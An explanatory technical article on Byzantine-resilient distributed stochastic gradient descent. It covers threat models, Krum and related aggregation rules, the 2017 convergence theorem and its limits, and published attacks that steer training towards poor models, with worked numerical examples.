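# Convergence Guarantees and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD

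## Distributed training and what a dishonest worker can send

Byzantine-resilient training is the branch of distributed machine learning that studies how to train one model on many computers when some of them send wrong results. Training a large model requires computing many gradients, the vectors that indicate how to change the model's parameters to reduce its error. Organisations spread this work over many machines and combine the results, usually by averaging them. But a single machine can move the average anywhere by sending a bad enough vector. Since 2017, researchers have proposed other ways of combining gradients and proved that training with them converges even when some machines misbehave. The strength of these guarantees depends on the assumptions about what a misbehaving machine can do and on the definition of convergence.

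### One round of training

A model with d parameters is a point x in d-dimensional space. A loss function Q(x) measures how badly the model performs, on average, over the data. The gradient ∇Q(x) points in the direction in which Q rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over all the data at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen examples (a mini-batch) and steps in the opposite direction of that estimate. The estimate is noisy but unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible mini-batches equals the true gradient.

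Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the standard distributed version. One machine, the parameter server, holds the model, and n workers compute gradients for it. In round t the server sends the current parameters xₜ to every worker. Each worker draws its own mini-batch, computes a gradient estimate and sends it back. The server then combines the n vectors it received, v₁ to vₙ, with a function F called the aggregation rule, and takes a step of size γₜ, the learning rate:

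xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(v₁, …, vₙ)

In ordinary practice F is the average, because averaging reduces noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of an honest gradient in a typical coordinate, and let V = dσ² be the total variance over all d coordinates, which is the expected squared distance between one honest gradient and the true one. (Many papers write σ² for V, which hides the dependence on dimension.) For a model with a million parameters, σ = 0.01 and a true gradient of length 1, V = 100, so an honest worker's vector typically lies at a distance of 10 from the true gradient, ten times that gradient's length. Averaging 20 such vectors divides V by 20 and reduces the distance to about 2.2. Making mini-batches b times larger also reduces the noise, dividing σ by √b.

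This arithmetic assumes that the honest workers draw their examples independently from the same data. That is reasonable in a data centre that shuffles its training set, but a poor fit for phones or hospitals, which each hold different data.

### Workers that the server does not own

When one company runs all the machines, a bad worker is usually a broken one. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora* that Meta's training of the Llama 3 405B model, on 16,384 processors, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from faulty processors or memory. The operator notices a crash and replaces the machine, but a machine that keeps running and returns wrong numbers is harder to spot.

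The problem is more serious when the workers belong to other people. In federated learning, data owners keep their data and compute updates locally. Google trained the language models in Gboard, its Android keyboard, this way for years. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports one run in which 8.5 million phones contributed gradients over 38 days, 6,500 of them per round. In Google's newer system, phones upload encrypted training data instead and secure server hardware computes the gradients, so a phone controls only the data it uploads, not the gradient. Three US nuclear-security laboratories also train models jointly without pooling their data. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes their setup, in which each site sends model weights to a central server.

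When training runs over the open internet, the organisers may not know who the workers are. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training a language model with 72 billion parameters in a run that anyone with enough hardware could join. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, and the aggregate in each round included updates from about 17 of them on average. In each round, a participant took 30 training steps on its own, then sent a compressed record of the change in its copy of the model, which was used in place of a gradient.

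### What a Byzantine worker may do

The word "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. In distributed computing it means a failure that can take any form. The published version of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network delays, skewed local data and deliberate attackers among the causes. The theory treats them all alike. It assumes that up to f of the n workers can send any vectors and have every advantage in choosing them, so a guarantee that holds against such workers also holds against a bug.

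In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule, see the vectors that the honest workers send in the same round, and can coordinate with each other. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, also assume that the attacker knows all the training data, every program in the system and the server's random bits, and can control a different set of machines in each round. They were motivated by federated learning, where an outsider can reprogram a phone.

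A Byzantine worker can affect the model only through the vector it submits. It cannot rewrite the parameters on the server, change the aggregation rule or alter an honest worker's message. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server, and note that standard replication techniques can remove this single point of failure. Communication runs in synchronous rounds and the server treats a missing vector as zero, so an attacker gains nothing by staying silent.

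The threat model also assumes that a Byzantine worker cannot send vectors in another worker's name. Otherwise f would not limit the influence of dishonest workers, since four out of 20 could outvote the rest by posing as them. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for training without a central server, makes this condition explicit by requiring cryptographically authenticated channels between participants. Authentication does not stop one person from registering several workers under separate identities, and in an open system each of those identities counts towards f.

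The server has to work from the gradient vectors alone. Checking a gradient means recomputing it, and Blanchard and colleagues observe that having several machines repeat the same heavy computation defeats the purpose of distributing it.

### One worker controls any weighted sum

Suppose the server combines the vectors by a fixed weighted sum,

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₙvₙ,

with no weight equal to zero. The average is the case in which every weight is 1/n. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single Byzantine worker can make F equal any vector U it likes. Let the dishonest worker be number n. It sends

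vₙ = (U − λ₁v₁ − … − λₙ₋₁vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

When the server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the other terms, the honest contributions cancel and U remains, which completes the proof. The server could prevent this by setting λₙ to zero, but it would have to identify the dishonest worker first.

In a small example, n = 20 workers train a model with two parameters. Nineteen honest workers send vectors that add up to (19, −38), so their average is (1, −2). The dishonest worker wants the server's average to be U = (−1, 2), which points in the opposite direction. For averaging, the formula becomes vₙ = 20U − (v₁ + … + v₁₉), which gives (−20, 40) − (19, −38) = (−39, 78). The 20 vectors then add up to (−20, 40), and the server's average is (−1, 2).

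An attacker that controls the step can move the parameters to any point z in a single round by choosing U = (xₜ − z)/γₜ, because then xₜ − γₜU = z.

A dishonest worker that knows all the other vectors can make the server's average exactly U, but the attack works nearly as well without that knowledge. The worker can compute one honest gradient estimate ĝ from its own data and send nU − (n − 1)ĝ. The server's average then differs from U by an error whose expected squared length is V(n − 1)/n. For 20 workers that is 0.95V, about the same as the noise in one honest gradient estimate.

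The vector (−39, 78) is 39 times as long as a typical honest one in this example, so a server that checked lengths would catch it. Colluding workers can do damage with much shorter vectors. If 4 of the 20 workers are Byzantine and g is the true gradient, they can make the expected average zero by each sending −4g, or reverse it to −g by each sending −9g. With the noisier figures used earlier, where g has length 1 and honest vectors have length about 10, −9g is shorter than a typical honest vector, so a limit on length would let it through.

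Averaging a random subset of the vectors does not make the rule safe either. Chen and colleagues reject that idea because the attacker knows the server's random bits, so it knows whether its own vector is drawn and which others are drawn with it, and it applies the same formula to the smaller group.

In the open run by Lidin and colleagues, a validator measured how much each contribution lowered the loss on a small sample of data and selected participants partly on that score. The system then rescaled the chosen updates relative to their median length before averaging them. The lemma does not cover this rule, because the weights now depend on the vectors themselves. If all 17 rescaled updates had the same length, replacing one of them could move the average by at most 2/17 of that length, about 12 per cent. A single participant can therefore still influence the model but can no longer move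 it to any point it chooses.

### What it means that SGD converges

If the loss is shaped like a bowl, convergence means that the parameters approach the bottom. The loss of a neural network is non-convex, with many valleys, ridges and flat stretches. Blanchard and colleagues call it generally hopeless, even on a single machine, to prove that the parameters tend to a local minimum. The usual guarantee is instead that the length of the true gradient, ∇Q(xₜ), tends to zero, so training approaches stationary points, where that gradient is zero.

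The argument is short. Suppose that all workers are honest, that v̄ is their average, and that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Then one step satisfies

E[Q(xₜ₊₁)] ≤ Q(xₜ) − γₜ‖∇Q(xₜ)‖² + ½Lγₜ² · E‖v̄‖².

The middle term is the expected progress, and the last accounts for noise and overshooting. Suppose the learning rates shrink so that the sum of γₜ² is finite while the sum of γₜ is infinite, as with γₜ = 1/t. As long as E‖v̄‖² stays bounded, the last term has a finite sum over all steps. The total progress is also finite, because the loss cannot fall below its minimum. Since the learning rates add up to infinity, the gradient cannot stay bounded away from zero.

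*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) proves this under slightly more general conditions and, with extra smoothness, shows that the expected squared gradient itself tends to zero. *Online Learning and Stochastic Approximations*, an older paper by Bottou, proves convergence with probability 1, provided that far from the origin the loss increases with distance from it, which keeps the parameters from diverging.

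With a constant learning rate γ ≤ 1/L, the same inequality gives a weaker result, that the average of ‖∇Q‖² over T rounds is at most 2(Q(x₁) − Q_min)/(γT) + γLV/n. The first term shrinks as T grows, leaving an error floor of γLV/n.

If the server's aggregation rule replaces v̄ with another vector F, the progress term becomes −γₜ⟨E F, ∇Q(xₜ)⟩. For the proof to work, the inner product must stay positive whatever the Byzantine workers send. This is the core requirement of the 2017 definition of resilience.

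The argument does not establish which kind of stationary point training approaches. Bottou lists local minima, saddle points, local maxima and plateaus as regions where the gradient goes to zero. Saddle points and maxima are usually unstable, because a little noise in the right direction pushes the parameters off them, but Bottou does not rule them out, since SGD's noise may have no component in that direction. Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues (2020) later proved in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* that, with probability 1, SGD avoids strict saddle points, which have at least one direction along which the loss curves downwards. Their theorem covers SGD without Byzantine interference.

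Reaching a minimum does not guarantee a good model, either. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained an image classifier, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. From a random starting point, plain SGD fitted the training images perfectly and classified 84.8 per cent of new images correctly. They then started from a network already trained on the same images with random labels. Plain SGD on the correct labels again reached 100 per cent on the training set, but only 56.0 per cent on new images. It had moved only a short way, to the nearest setting of the weights that fitted the labels.

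The effect of the starting point depends on the training recipe. When Liu and colleagues added data augmentation and a penalty on large weights, runs from the two starting points ended at 94.7 and 94.2 per cent. With plain SGD and plain averaging, however, a single Byzantine worker could move the model to the bad starting point in one round and send honest gradients from then on. The convergence theorem would apply to every later round, and the gradient would still go to zero.

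## 2017: a definition of resilience that guarantees convergence

In 2017 Blanchard and colleagues defined Byzantine resilience as the descent condition (a positive inner product) together with a bound on the size of the aggregate. They also proposed an aggregation rule that meets this definition when the noise is small enough, and proved that training with this rule converges.

### The definition

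Let G be the random gradient that an honest worker sends at the current parameters, and let g be its mean, the true gradient. The honest workers send independent draws of G. The f Byzantine workers send any random vectors, which may depend on the honest ones, and may occupy any f of the n positions. For an angle α of at least 0° and less than 90°, an aggregation rule F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if, whatever those f vectors are,

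(i) ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0, and

(ii) for k = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ᵏ is at most a linear combination of products of honest moments E‖G‖ᵃ · E‖G‖ᵇ · … whose exponents a, b, … add up to k.

Condition (i) is the descent condition with a margin. If E F lies in the ball of radius r around g, then E F = g + e for some error e no longer than r, so ⟨E F, g⟩ = ‖g‖² + ⟨e, g⟩ ≥ ‖g‖² − r‖g‖. Setting sin α = r/‖g‖ gives the inequality in (i). When r is smaller than ‖g‖, the ball does not contain the origin, and every vector in it makes an angle of at most α with g. If r is half of ‖g‖, then α is 30° and the expected progress is at least half of what the exact gradient would give. If r equals ‖g‖, the ball contains the zero vector and progress is no longer guaranteed.

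Condition (i) is weaker than the picture suggests, because it constrains only the component of E F along g. With g = (1, 0) and α = 30°, an expected aggregate of (0.5, 10) satisfies (i) although it points 87° away from g.

Condition (ii) is needed because condition (i) constrains only the expected value of F. Under (i) alone, an attacker could make F jump between g + Mu and g − Mu with equal probability, where u is a fixed direction and M is enormous. The expected aggregate would be exactly g, but each step would move the parameters far off course. Condition (ii) prevents this by limiting the size of F relative to the size of honest gradients. The second moment, E‖F‖², appears in the one-step inequality for SGD. The third and fourth moments are needed for Bottou's older proof, which must show that the parameters stay bounded. That proof tracks (‖x‖² − D)² outside a ball of squared radius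 D. This quantity has degree four in the parameters, so a single step changes it by terms up to order γ⁴‖F‖⁴, and the proof must bound the expected value of each term.

### Why the most central vector is a bad choice

A server that wants to avoid the average could output one of the vectors it received, the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that this rule tolerates one Byzantine worker and fails against two. The reason is an identity that holds for any point U, with v̄ the average of all n received vectors:

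Σᵢ ‖U − vᵢ‖² = n‖U − v̄‖² + Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − v̄‖².

The last sum does not depend on U, so the rule selects the vector closest to v̄. One colluder sends a distant vector that pulls v̄ away from the honest workers, and the other sends a vector equal to the displaced average.

Suppose 18 of 20 workers are honest and send vectors very close to g, while the other two collude and send −37g and −g. The average of the 20 vectors is then about (18g − 37g − g)/20 = −g, which is the second colluder's vector. The squared distances from −g to the other vectors add up to about 18 × 4 + 36² = 1,368 in units of ‖g‖², compared with 38² + 2² = 1,448 for an honest vector. The server selects the vector with the smallest sum, so it picks −g and steps uphill.

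A lone attacker has no second attacker to help it move the average. With 20 workers, the server selects the attacker's vector only if it is at most 10/9 times as far from the honest average as the nearest honest vector is.

Blanchard and colleagues also considered a majority-based rule that examines every subset of n − f vectors and keeps the one with the smallest diameter. This works better because a remote vector can belong to a tight subset only if all the other members are remote too. But the number of subsets grows very quickly, from 4,845 with 20 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, to about 5 × 10²⁰ with 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine.

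### Krum

Krum keeps the idea of measuring distances but counts only the near ones. (The name is that of a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire.) In each round the server does the following:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of received vectors.
2. For each vector vᵢ, it keeps the distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other vectors and drops the remaining f + 1.
3. It adds up the distances it kept. The sum is the score of vᵢ.
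4. It outputs the vector with the lowest score, and in a tie the one from the worker with the lowest number.

With n = 20 and f = 4, each vector's score covers its 14 nearest neighbours and leaves out the 5 farthest vectors. The computation time is of order n²(d + log n), so it grows linearly with model size.

The two colluders from the previous example now fail. With f = 2, the server scores each vector against its 16 nearest neighbours. An honest vector has 17 other honest vectors close by, so its score is near zero and the remote vector −37g does not contribute to it. The vector −g has a score of about 64.

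Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, which allows at most 8 Byzantine workers out of 20. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether that limit is necessary. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that it is not, by analysing a version of Krum that drops one vector fewer and tolerates any f below n/2.

Krum outputs a single vector, which wastes the work of all the other honest workers. The 2017 paper therefore also defines m-Krum, which selects a vector, removes it from the list, repeats this m times and averages the results. Each selected vector satisfies the descent condition, and so does their average, because an inner product with g is linear. The proof sketch gives m-Krum the same angle α as Krum, without accounting for the noise that averaging removes. Running the selection m times also takes m times as much computation. A faster version computes the scores once and averages the m best vectors, but the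 paper left its resilience as an open question. Practitioners mostly use this faster version, usually called MultiKrum. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, published the first proof that it is robust, under a newer definition.

### Why a selected Byzantine vector lies near honest ones

The result about Krum reads as follows. If 2f + 2 < n and

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖, where η(n, f)² = 2 · [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ],

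then Krum is (α, f)-resilient, with sin α = η(n, f)·√d·σ/‖g‖. The inequality is the variance condition: it requires honest noise to be small relative to the true gradient. The proof establishes the ball picture, with a radius of η(n, f)·√d·σ.

If Krum selects an honest vector, that vector is a noisy estimate of g, and its expected squared distance to the average of its honest neighbours is at most 2V, where V = dσ² as before.

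The hard case is when the selected vector B is Byzantine, since B may be anything and may depend on all the honest vectors. The proof uses the fact that B has the lowest score, so its score is no higher than that of any honest vector v. The score of v includes distances to honest neighbours, which average at most 2V. It may also include distances to Byzantine neighbours, which the attackers control. But v has f + 1 non-neighbours and there are only f Byzantine workers, so at least one non-neighbour is honest. Every neighbour of v is at least as close to v as that honest vector is, so even the distances the attackers control are no larger than a distance between two honest vectors.

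So v has a modest score whatever the attackers send, and B's score is at least as low. With 20 workers and 4 Byzantine, at least 10 of B's 14 neighbours are honest, and a low score means B lies close to their average. Blanchard and colleagues compare this to the median of a list of numbers, which lies between two honest values when more than half of the values are honest.

The bounds in the proof overestimate the harm an attacker can do. The proof replaces the distance to one distant honest vector with the sum of distances to all n − f − 1 of them, and it adds up the errors of every worker that Krum could select, although Krum selects only one. These sums make η(n, f) grow with the number of workers, like √n when f is fixed and like n when f is a fixed share of n. Adding honest workers therefore makes the condition harder to meet, although the extra vectors carry more information about g.

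The proof also treats the average of the selected vector's honest neighbours as an unbiased estimate of g, which is not justified. Each honest vector is unbiased, but which of them are neighbours of B depends on their values, and an attacker can place B so that their average is biased. Bounding this bias separately repairs the proof and increases the radius by at most √((n − f)/(n − 2f − 2)) · √d·σ. For 20 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, the constant rises from 9.55 to about 10.8. The conclusion still holds, and the figures below use the published constant.

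Other rules satisfy the same definition with other constants. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, proved it for the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to the received vectors, and for the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately. With 20 workers, the constants are:

| Byzantine workers (f) | Krum | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median |
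|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 9.55 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 28.4 | 20.8 | 3.5 |

The last column falls as f rises only because its formula is √(n − f). More attackers do not make the median more accurate.

### The convergence theorem

The 2017 theorem covers SGD in which the server aggregates with Krum and at least n − f workers are honest in every round. Write σ(x) for the noise per coordinate at the parameters x. The assumptions are:

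- The loss Q is never negative and has three continuous derivatives.
- The learning rates γₜ have an infinite sum, and their squares have a finite sum.
- Honest gradients are unbiased, and for k = 2, 3 and 4 their moments E‖G(x)‖ᵏ are at most Aₖ + Bₖ‖x‖ᵏ, for some constants Aₖ and Bₖ.
- For one fixed angle α below 90°, the inequality η(n, f)·√d·σ(x) ≤ ‖∇Q(x)‖·sin α holds at every x.
- Far from the origin, where ‖x‖² ≥ D, the gradient has at least some fixed length ε > 0, and the angle between x and ∇Q(x) is at most some β smaller than 90° − α.

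The conclusion is that ∇Q(xₜ) tends to zero with probability 1.

All the conditions except the one on variance come from Bottou, though the last is stricter here. Bottou requires only that the gradient far from the origin has a positive inner product with x, so that a descent step leads back towards the origin. With Byzantine workers, the step can deviate from the gradient by an angle of up to α, so β must be below 90° − α. If α is 60°, for example, β must be below 30°. Neural networks do not always meet this condition, because saturating activation functions can make the loss flatten out at infinity. Bottou recommends adding a small linear term to the activation function to prevent this.

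The proof first shows that the parameters stay in a bounded region. Outside the horizon D, the expected step points inwards because α + β is less than 90°, and the moment bounds keep the random part of the steps small enough not to undo this. This argument relies on the expected step lying in a ball around the gradient, which is a stronger requirement than condition (i). Condition (i) alone would allow an expected step at 87° to the gradient, which could point outwards. The remark by Blanchard and colleagues that the analysis rests only on (α, f)-resilience is therefore slightly overstated.

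Inside a bounded region, all the relevant quantities have fixed bounds. The argument for honest SGD then still applies with the progress multiplied by 1 − sin α, so the sum of γₜ(1 − sin α)‖∇Q(xₜ)‖² is finite. If ‖∇Q(xₜ)‖² converges, its limit must be zero. The proof shows that it converges using the quasi-martingale convergence theorem, under which a non-negative random sequence converges if its expected per-round increases have a finite sum.

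### How large the gradient must be

With 20 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, η² = 2 × [16 + (56 + 240)/10] = 91.2, so η is about 9.55. A small image classifier has about 80,000 parameters, and √80,000 is about 283, so the true gradient must be longer than about 2,700σ. Equivalently, the root-mean-square size of a gradient coordinate must exceed about 9.55 times the noise in one coordinate, whatever the dimension.

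In the earlier example, the model had a million parameters, the true gradient had length 1, and honest vectors were about 10 away from it. The variance condition would require that distance to be below 0.105. Since noise falls with the square root of the mini-batch size, each worker would need a mini-batch about 9,100 times as large.

*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) tested the condition in real training by measuring the ratio of noise to gradient length for honest workers over the first 100 steps of training an image classifier. With 18 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, the ratio must be below 1/η(18, 5), or about 0.08. Even with the largest mini-batch tried, 256 images, the measured ratio was too high for Multi-Krum. A rule that averages the tightest subset of n − f vectors has a milder requirement. Mini-batches of 128 met it with one Byzantine worker, but even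 256 was not enough with five. The condition usually gets harder to meet later in training, as the gradient shrinks.

*Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) points out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and adds that theorists had no other way to test a rule for (α, f)-resilience. Still, a short calculation shows that the condition is not entirely an artefact of a wasteful proof. In the noisy million-parameter example, with V = 100 and ‖g‖ = 1, suppose that four of the 20 workers send −g. In such a high dimension, distances between independent noisy vectors hardly vary. Two honest vectors are at a squared distance of about 2V = 200, but −g is at only about V + 4 = 104 from each honest vector, because it carries no noise of its own. The score of −g is then about 11 × 104 = 1,144, since the other three copies of −g add nothing. An honest vector scores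 about 4 × 104 + 10 × 200 = 2,416. Krum therefore selects −g, and the model moves in the direction that increases the loss.

The four workers could even send nothing, since the server counts a missing vector as zero. By the same arithmetic, Krum selects a zero vector whenever ‖g‖ is below roughly 1.2·√V, and training stops. The theorem guarantees descent only when ‖g‖ is above 9.55·√V, but these simple attacks already fail above roughly 1.2·√V.

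### Why the noise would have to vanish

At a stationary point the true gradient is zero, so the variance condition requires σ(x) to be zero too. The assumptions guarantee that a stationary point exists, because the loss rises outwards far from the origin and its lowest point must therefore lie inside the horizon. At that point, every honest worker would have to compute a gradient of exactly zero from every mini-batch.

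A model with one parameter shows how restrictive the variance condition is. Suppose the model predicts a single number x, half of the training examples have the label 0 and half the label 2, and the loss on each example is half the squared error. The best prediction is x = 1. The gradient on one example is x or x − 2, so the true gradient is x − 1 and the noise σ is 1 everywhere, including at the minimum. With 20 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, and one example per mini-batch, the condition holds only where |x − 1| > 9.55. With mini-batches of 100 examples, it fails only within 0.955 of the minimum, but no finite mini-batch removes this interval entirely.

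The noise does vanish if the model fits every example so well that each has zero gradient. Very large networks can come close to this on their training data, but contradictory labels, as in the example above, rule it out. Bottou had already noted that the variance of the update generally stays positive even at the solution. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) calls vanishing variance a "non-standard assumption" when discussing a related criterion.

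Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) turned this into an impossibility result in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*. In their setting, honest workers add random noise of a fixed size to each gradient so that the server cannot infer individual training examples from it. They prove that no aggregation rule can then satisfy the variance condition at all parameter settings, because at some settings the gradient is smaller than any fixed amount of noise. They replace it with a weaker condition that need only hold where the gradient norm is larger than a threshold τ. Under this condition, the smallest expected squared gradient norm over T rounds is at most the larger of τ² and a term that shrinks like (log T)/√T. Given enough rounds, training therefore reaches a gradient norm of about τ or smaller at least once, but the bound never falls below τ². They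 later added a note at the front of the paper calling (α, f)-resilience a restrictive model.

Blanchard and colleagues knew about the problem. They advise reading their theorem as saying that the parameters reach an "almost flat" basin where ‖∇Q‖ ≤ η(n, f)·√d·σ. That reading is sensible, but it isn't what the theorem states, since the proof uses the variance condition everywhere. Even under that reading, nothing stops Byzantine workers from pushing the parameters along the basin or uphill within it. How flat the basin is also depends on the noise. In the example with 80,000 parameters, it includes every point whose gradient is shorter than 2,700σ.

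A later paper by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, identifies the need for a low ratio of noise to gradient as the main weakness of existing defences. It reduces the ratio by having workers send momentum, a running average of their past gradients. *Fixing by Mixing* instead bounds Krum's error by a multiple of the spread of the honest vectors, however large that spread is.

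### What the definition leaves open

Even where the variance condition holds, (α, f)-resilience only weakly constrains any single coordinate of the aggregate. The inner product sums over all d coordinates, so a large error in one can be offset by small correct contributions from the rest. A ball of radius 2,700σ also allows the whole displacement to fall in one coordinate, where honest values differ by about σ. An attack published in 2018 exploits this.

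Xie and colleagues found a related weakness by changing the threat model. They let an attacker corrupt up to f values in each coordinate in transit, across any number of workers. Suppose the attacker changes one value in each of the 20 vectors, each in a different coordinate. Every coordinate still has at least 19 correct values, but no vector is fully correct. Krum outputs one of the received vectors, so it must output a corrupted one. A coordinate-wise median would discard all 20 bad values.

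The definition also does not determine which stationary point training reaches. It lets the expected step deviate from the gradient by a fixed angle in every round, in a direction the attacker chooses, as long as the loss keeps falling. This matters most on the ridge between two valleys, where the true gradient g runs along the ridge and a small sideways push determines which valley the parameters enter. Condition (i) does not restrict that push, because it is perpendicular to g. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) concludes that convergence alone should not be the target, since the parameters may converge to an ineffectual model.

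Finally, the definition applies to one round at a time, while an attacker can push in the same direction in every round. Honest noise is independent between rounds and mostly cancels. Over 10,000 rounds with a constant learning rate γ, noise of size σ in one coordinate moves that parameter by about 100γσ in a random direction. A bias of 0.1σ that never changes sign moves it by 1,000γσ, unless the gradient in that coordinate grows enough to offset the bias. In any single round, the biased value lies well inside the range of honest ones, so an aggregation rule that keeps no record of earlier rounds cannot distinguish it from noise.

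## 2018: an attack that leaves convergence intact and ruins the model

The convergence theorem of Blanchard and colleagues does not determine which stationary point training reaches, and some stationary points are useless models. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) present an attack that exploits this. They argue that when a model has many parameters, Byzantine workers can steer training towards an ineffective model by sending vectors that Krum and similar rules accept. The attack works because these rules compare whole vectors by distance, so they accept a vector with one coordinate shifted by an amount hundreds of times larger than the honest workers' disagreement there.

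Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019) later named the two levels of protection in their paper on *AGGREGATHOR*, a system that adds robust aggregation to TensorFlow. With a weakly resilient rule, training converges to some state despite the Byzantine workers, and with a strongly resilient rule, that state is one that training without Byzantine workers could have reached. They class Krum as weakly resilient.

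### How steady progress can end in the wrong valley

A model with two parameters is enough to show the difference. The following example is constructed for illustration and does not come from the papers. Its loss is

Q(x, y) = (x² − 1)²/4 − x/10 + y²/2.

The loss has two valleys along x with a ridge between them, and the term −x/10 makes the right-hand valley deeper. The good minimum is near x = 1.05, with a loss of about −0.10, and the bad one is near x = −0.95, with a loss of about 0.10. A saddle point lies between them, near x = −0.10. Along y, the loss is a simple bowl.

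The true gradient is (x³ − x − 0.1, y). Gradient descent from (0.2, 3) with a step size of 0.1 takes y to zero and x to the good minimum. Suppose Byzantine workers add 1 to the x-component of the aggregated gradient in each of the first four steps, then behave honestly.

| Step | Position (x, y) | True gradient | Gradient applied | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.200, 3.000) | (−0.292, 3.000) | (0.708, 3.000) | 19° |
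| 2 | (0.129, 2.700) | (−0.227, 2.700) | (0.773, 2.700) | 21° |
| 3 | (0.052, 2.430) | (−0.152, 2.430) | (0.848, 2.430) | 23° |
| 4 | (−0.033, 2.187) | (−0.067, 2.187) | (0.933, 2.187) | 25° |

The fourth step ends at (−0.126, 1.968), just beyond the ridge. The true gradient in x is now positive, about 0.024, so honest descent moves x further left until it settles near −0.95. Three attacked steps would not have been enough, because at x = −0.033 honest descent still leads back to the good minimum.

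All four steps meet the descent condition. The inner product of the applied gradient with the true one is at least 96 per cent of ‖g‖², and the error, which has length 1, stays well inside the ball that (α, f)-resilience allows for α = 30°. The loss falls at every step, from 4.71 at the start to 2.19 after the fourth, so the loss curve would not reveal a problem. The gradient then goes to zero, as a convergence theorem guarantees.

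The attack works because, while y is large, the true gradient is long and nearly perpendicular to x, so a push along x hardly changes the inner product. The attackers have to act early, since once y is close to zero, the true gradient anywhere between the two minima is shorter than 0.5, and a push of 1 would reverse it and break the descent condition.

The example also shows that the definition of strong resilience is incomplete. A run without Byzantine workers could reach the bad minimum too if it started at x = −0.5, so the definition has to fix the starting point. With noisy gradients, it has to consider how likely honest training is to end at each minimum, since noise alone sometimes carries a run over a ridge.

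### A large error that looks like ordinary noise

The example used a push of 1. To see how large a push a real aggregation rule lets through, let δ be the typical gap between two honest gradients in one coordinate, which is √2·σ for independent noise of standard deviation σ. The squared distance between the two vectors is the sum of d squared gaps, or about dδ², so the vectors lie about δ√d apart. Damaskinos and colleagues compare this to the diagonal of a unit cube, which is √2 in two dimensions, √3 in three and √d in d. In a model with 80,000 parameters, two honest vectors are about 283δ apart, even though they differ by only about δ in a typical coordinate.

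The attackers use this distance as room to add a large number E to a single coordinate of the honest vectors' average. *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019), a proposal for federated learning, similarly notes that Krum filters out vectors that are outliers as a whole, but not those that are outliers in individual coordinates. *Secure-CHG* (2026) makes the same argument for late training and concludes that ranking by distance cannot separate malicious updates from honest ones, because a malicious update can lie at a distance of the same order as the distances between honest updates. The attackers have even more room than this suggests, because the average has almost no noise of its own and so starts out closer to the honest vectors than they are to each other.

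Lecture slides from EPFL, where El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault worked, make the same point using angles. In very high dimension, even a cone with a small angle around the true gradient is extremely wide. A deviation of 1° allows a sideways error of about 1.7 per cent of the gradient's length. With a million parameters, the typical coordinate of the gradient is 0.1 per cent of that length. An aggregate that is 1° off could therefore have an error in one coordinate 17 times as large as a typical gradient coordinate.

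Using a different norm to measure distance does not remove the problem. The p-norm of a vector adds up the p-th powers of its coordinates' absolute values and takes the p-th root, so p = 2 gives ordinary Euclidean length. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that the attackers' margin grows at least like the p-th root of the dimension d, which is d itself when p = 1. As p increases, the norm approaches the largest absolute value among the coordinates, so bounding it prevents a huge error in any one of them. But an attacker can then shift all d coordinates by about δ each, for a total Euclidean displacement of about δ√d.

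A server that examined coordinates one at a time would notice the one-coordinate attack immediately. *A Little Is Enough* points out that even the best worker's vector has a few coordinates far from the mean. But with normally distributed noise, the farthest of 80,000 coordinates would be only four or five σ from the mean, whereas the attack moves its coordinate by hundreds of σ.

### How large the error can be

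El Mhamdi and colleagues worked out the margin for Krum and two other rules, Brute and GeoMed. Brute is the majority-based rule that Blanchard and colleagues had found required too much computation. It averages the subset of n − f vectors with the smallest diameter (the largest distance between any two vectors in the subset), and later papers call it minimum-diameter averaging. GeoMed relies on the geometric median, and El Mhamdi and colleagues had no value for its angle α.

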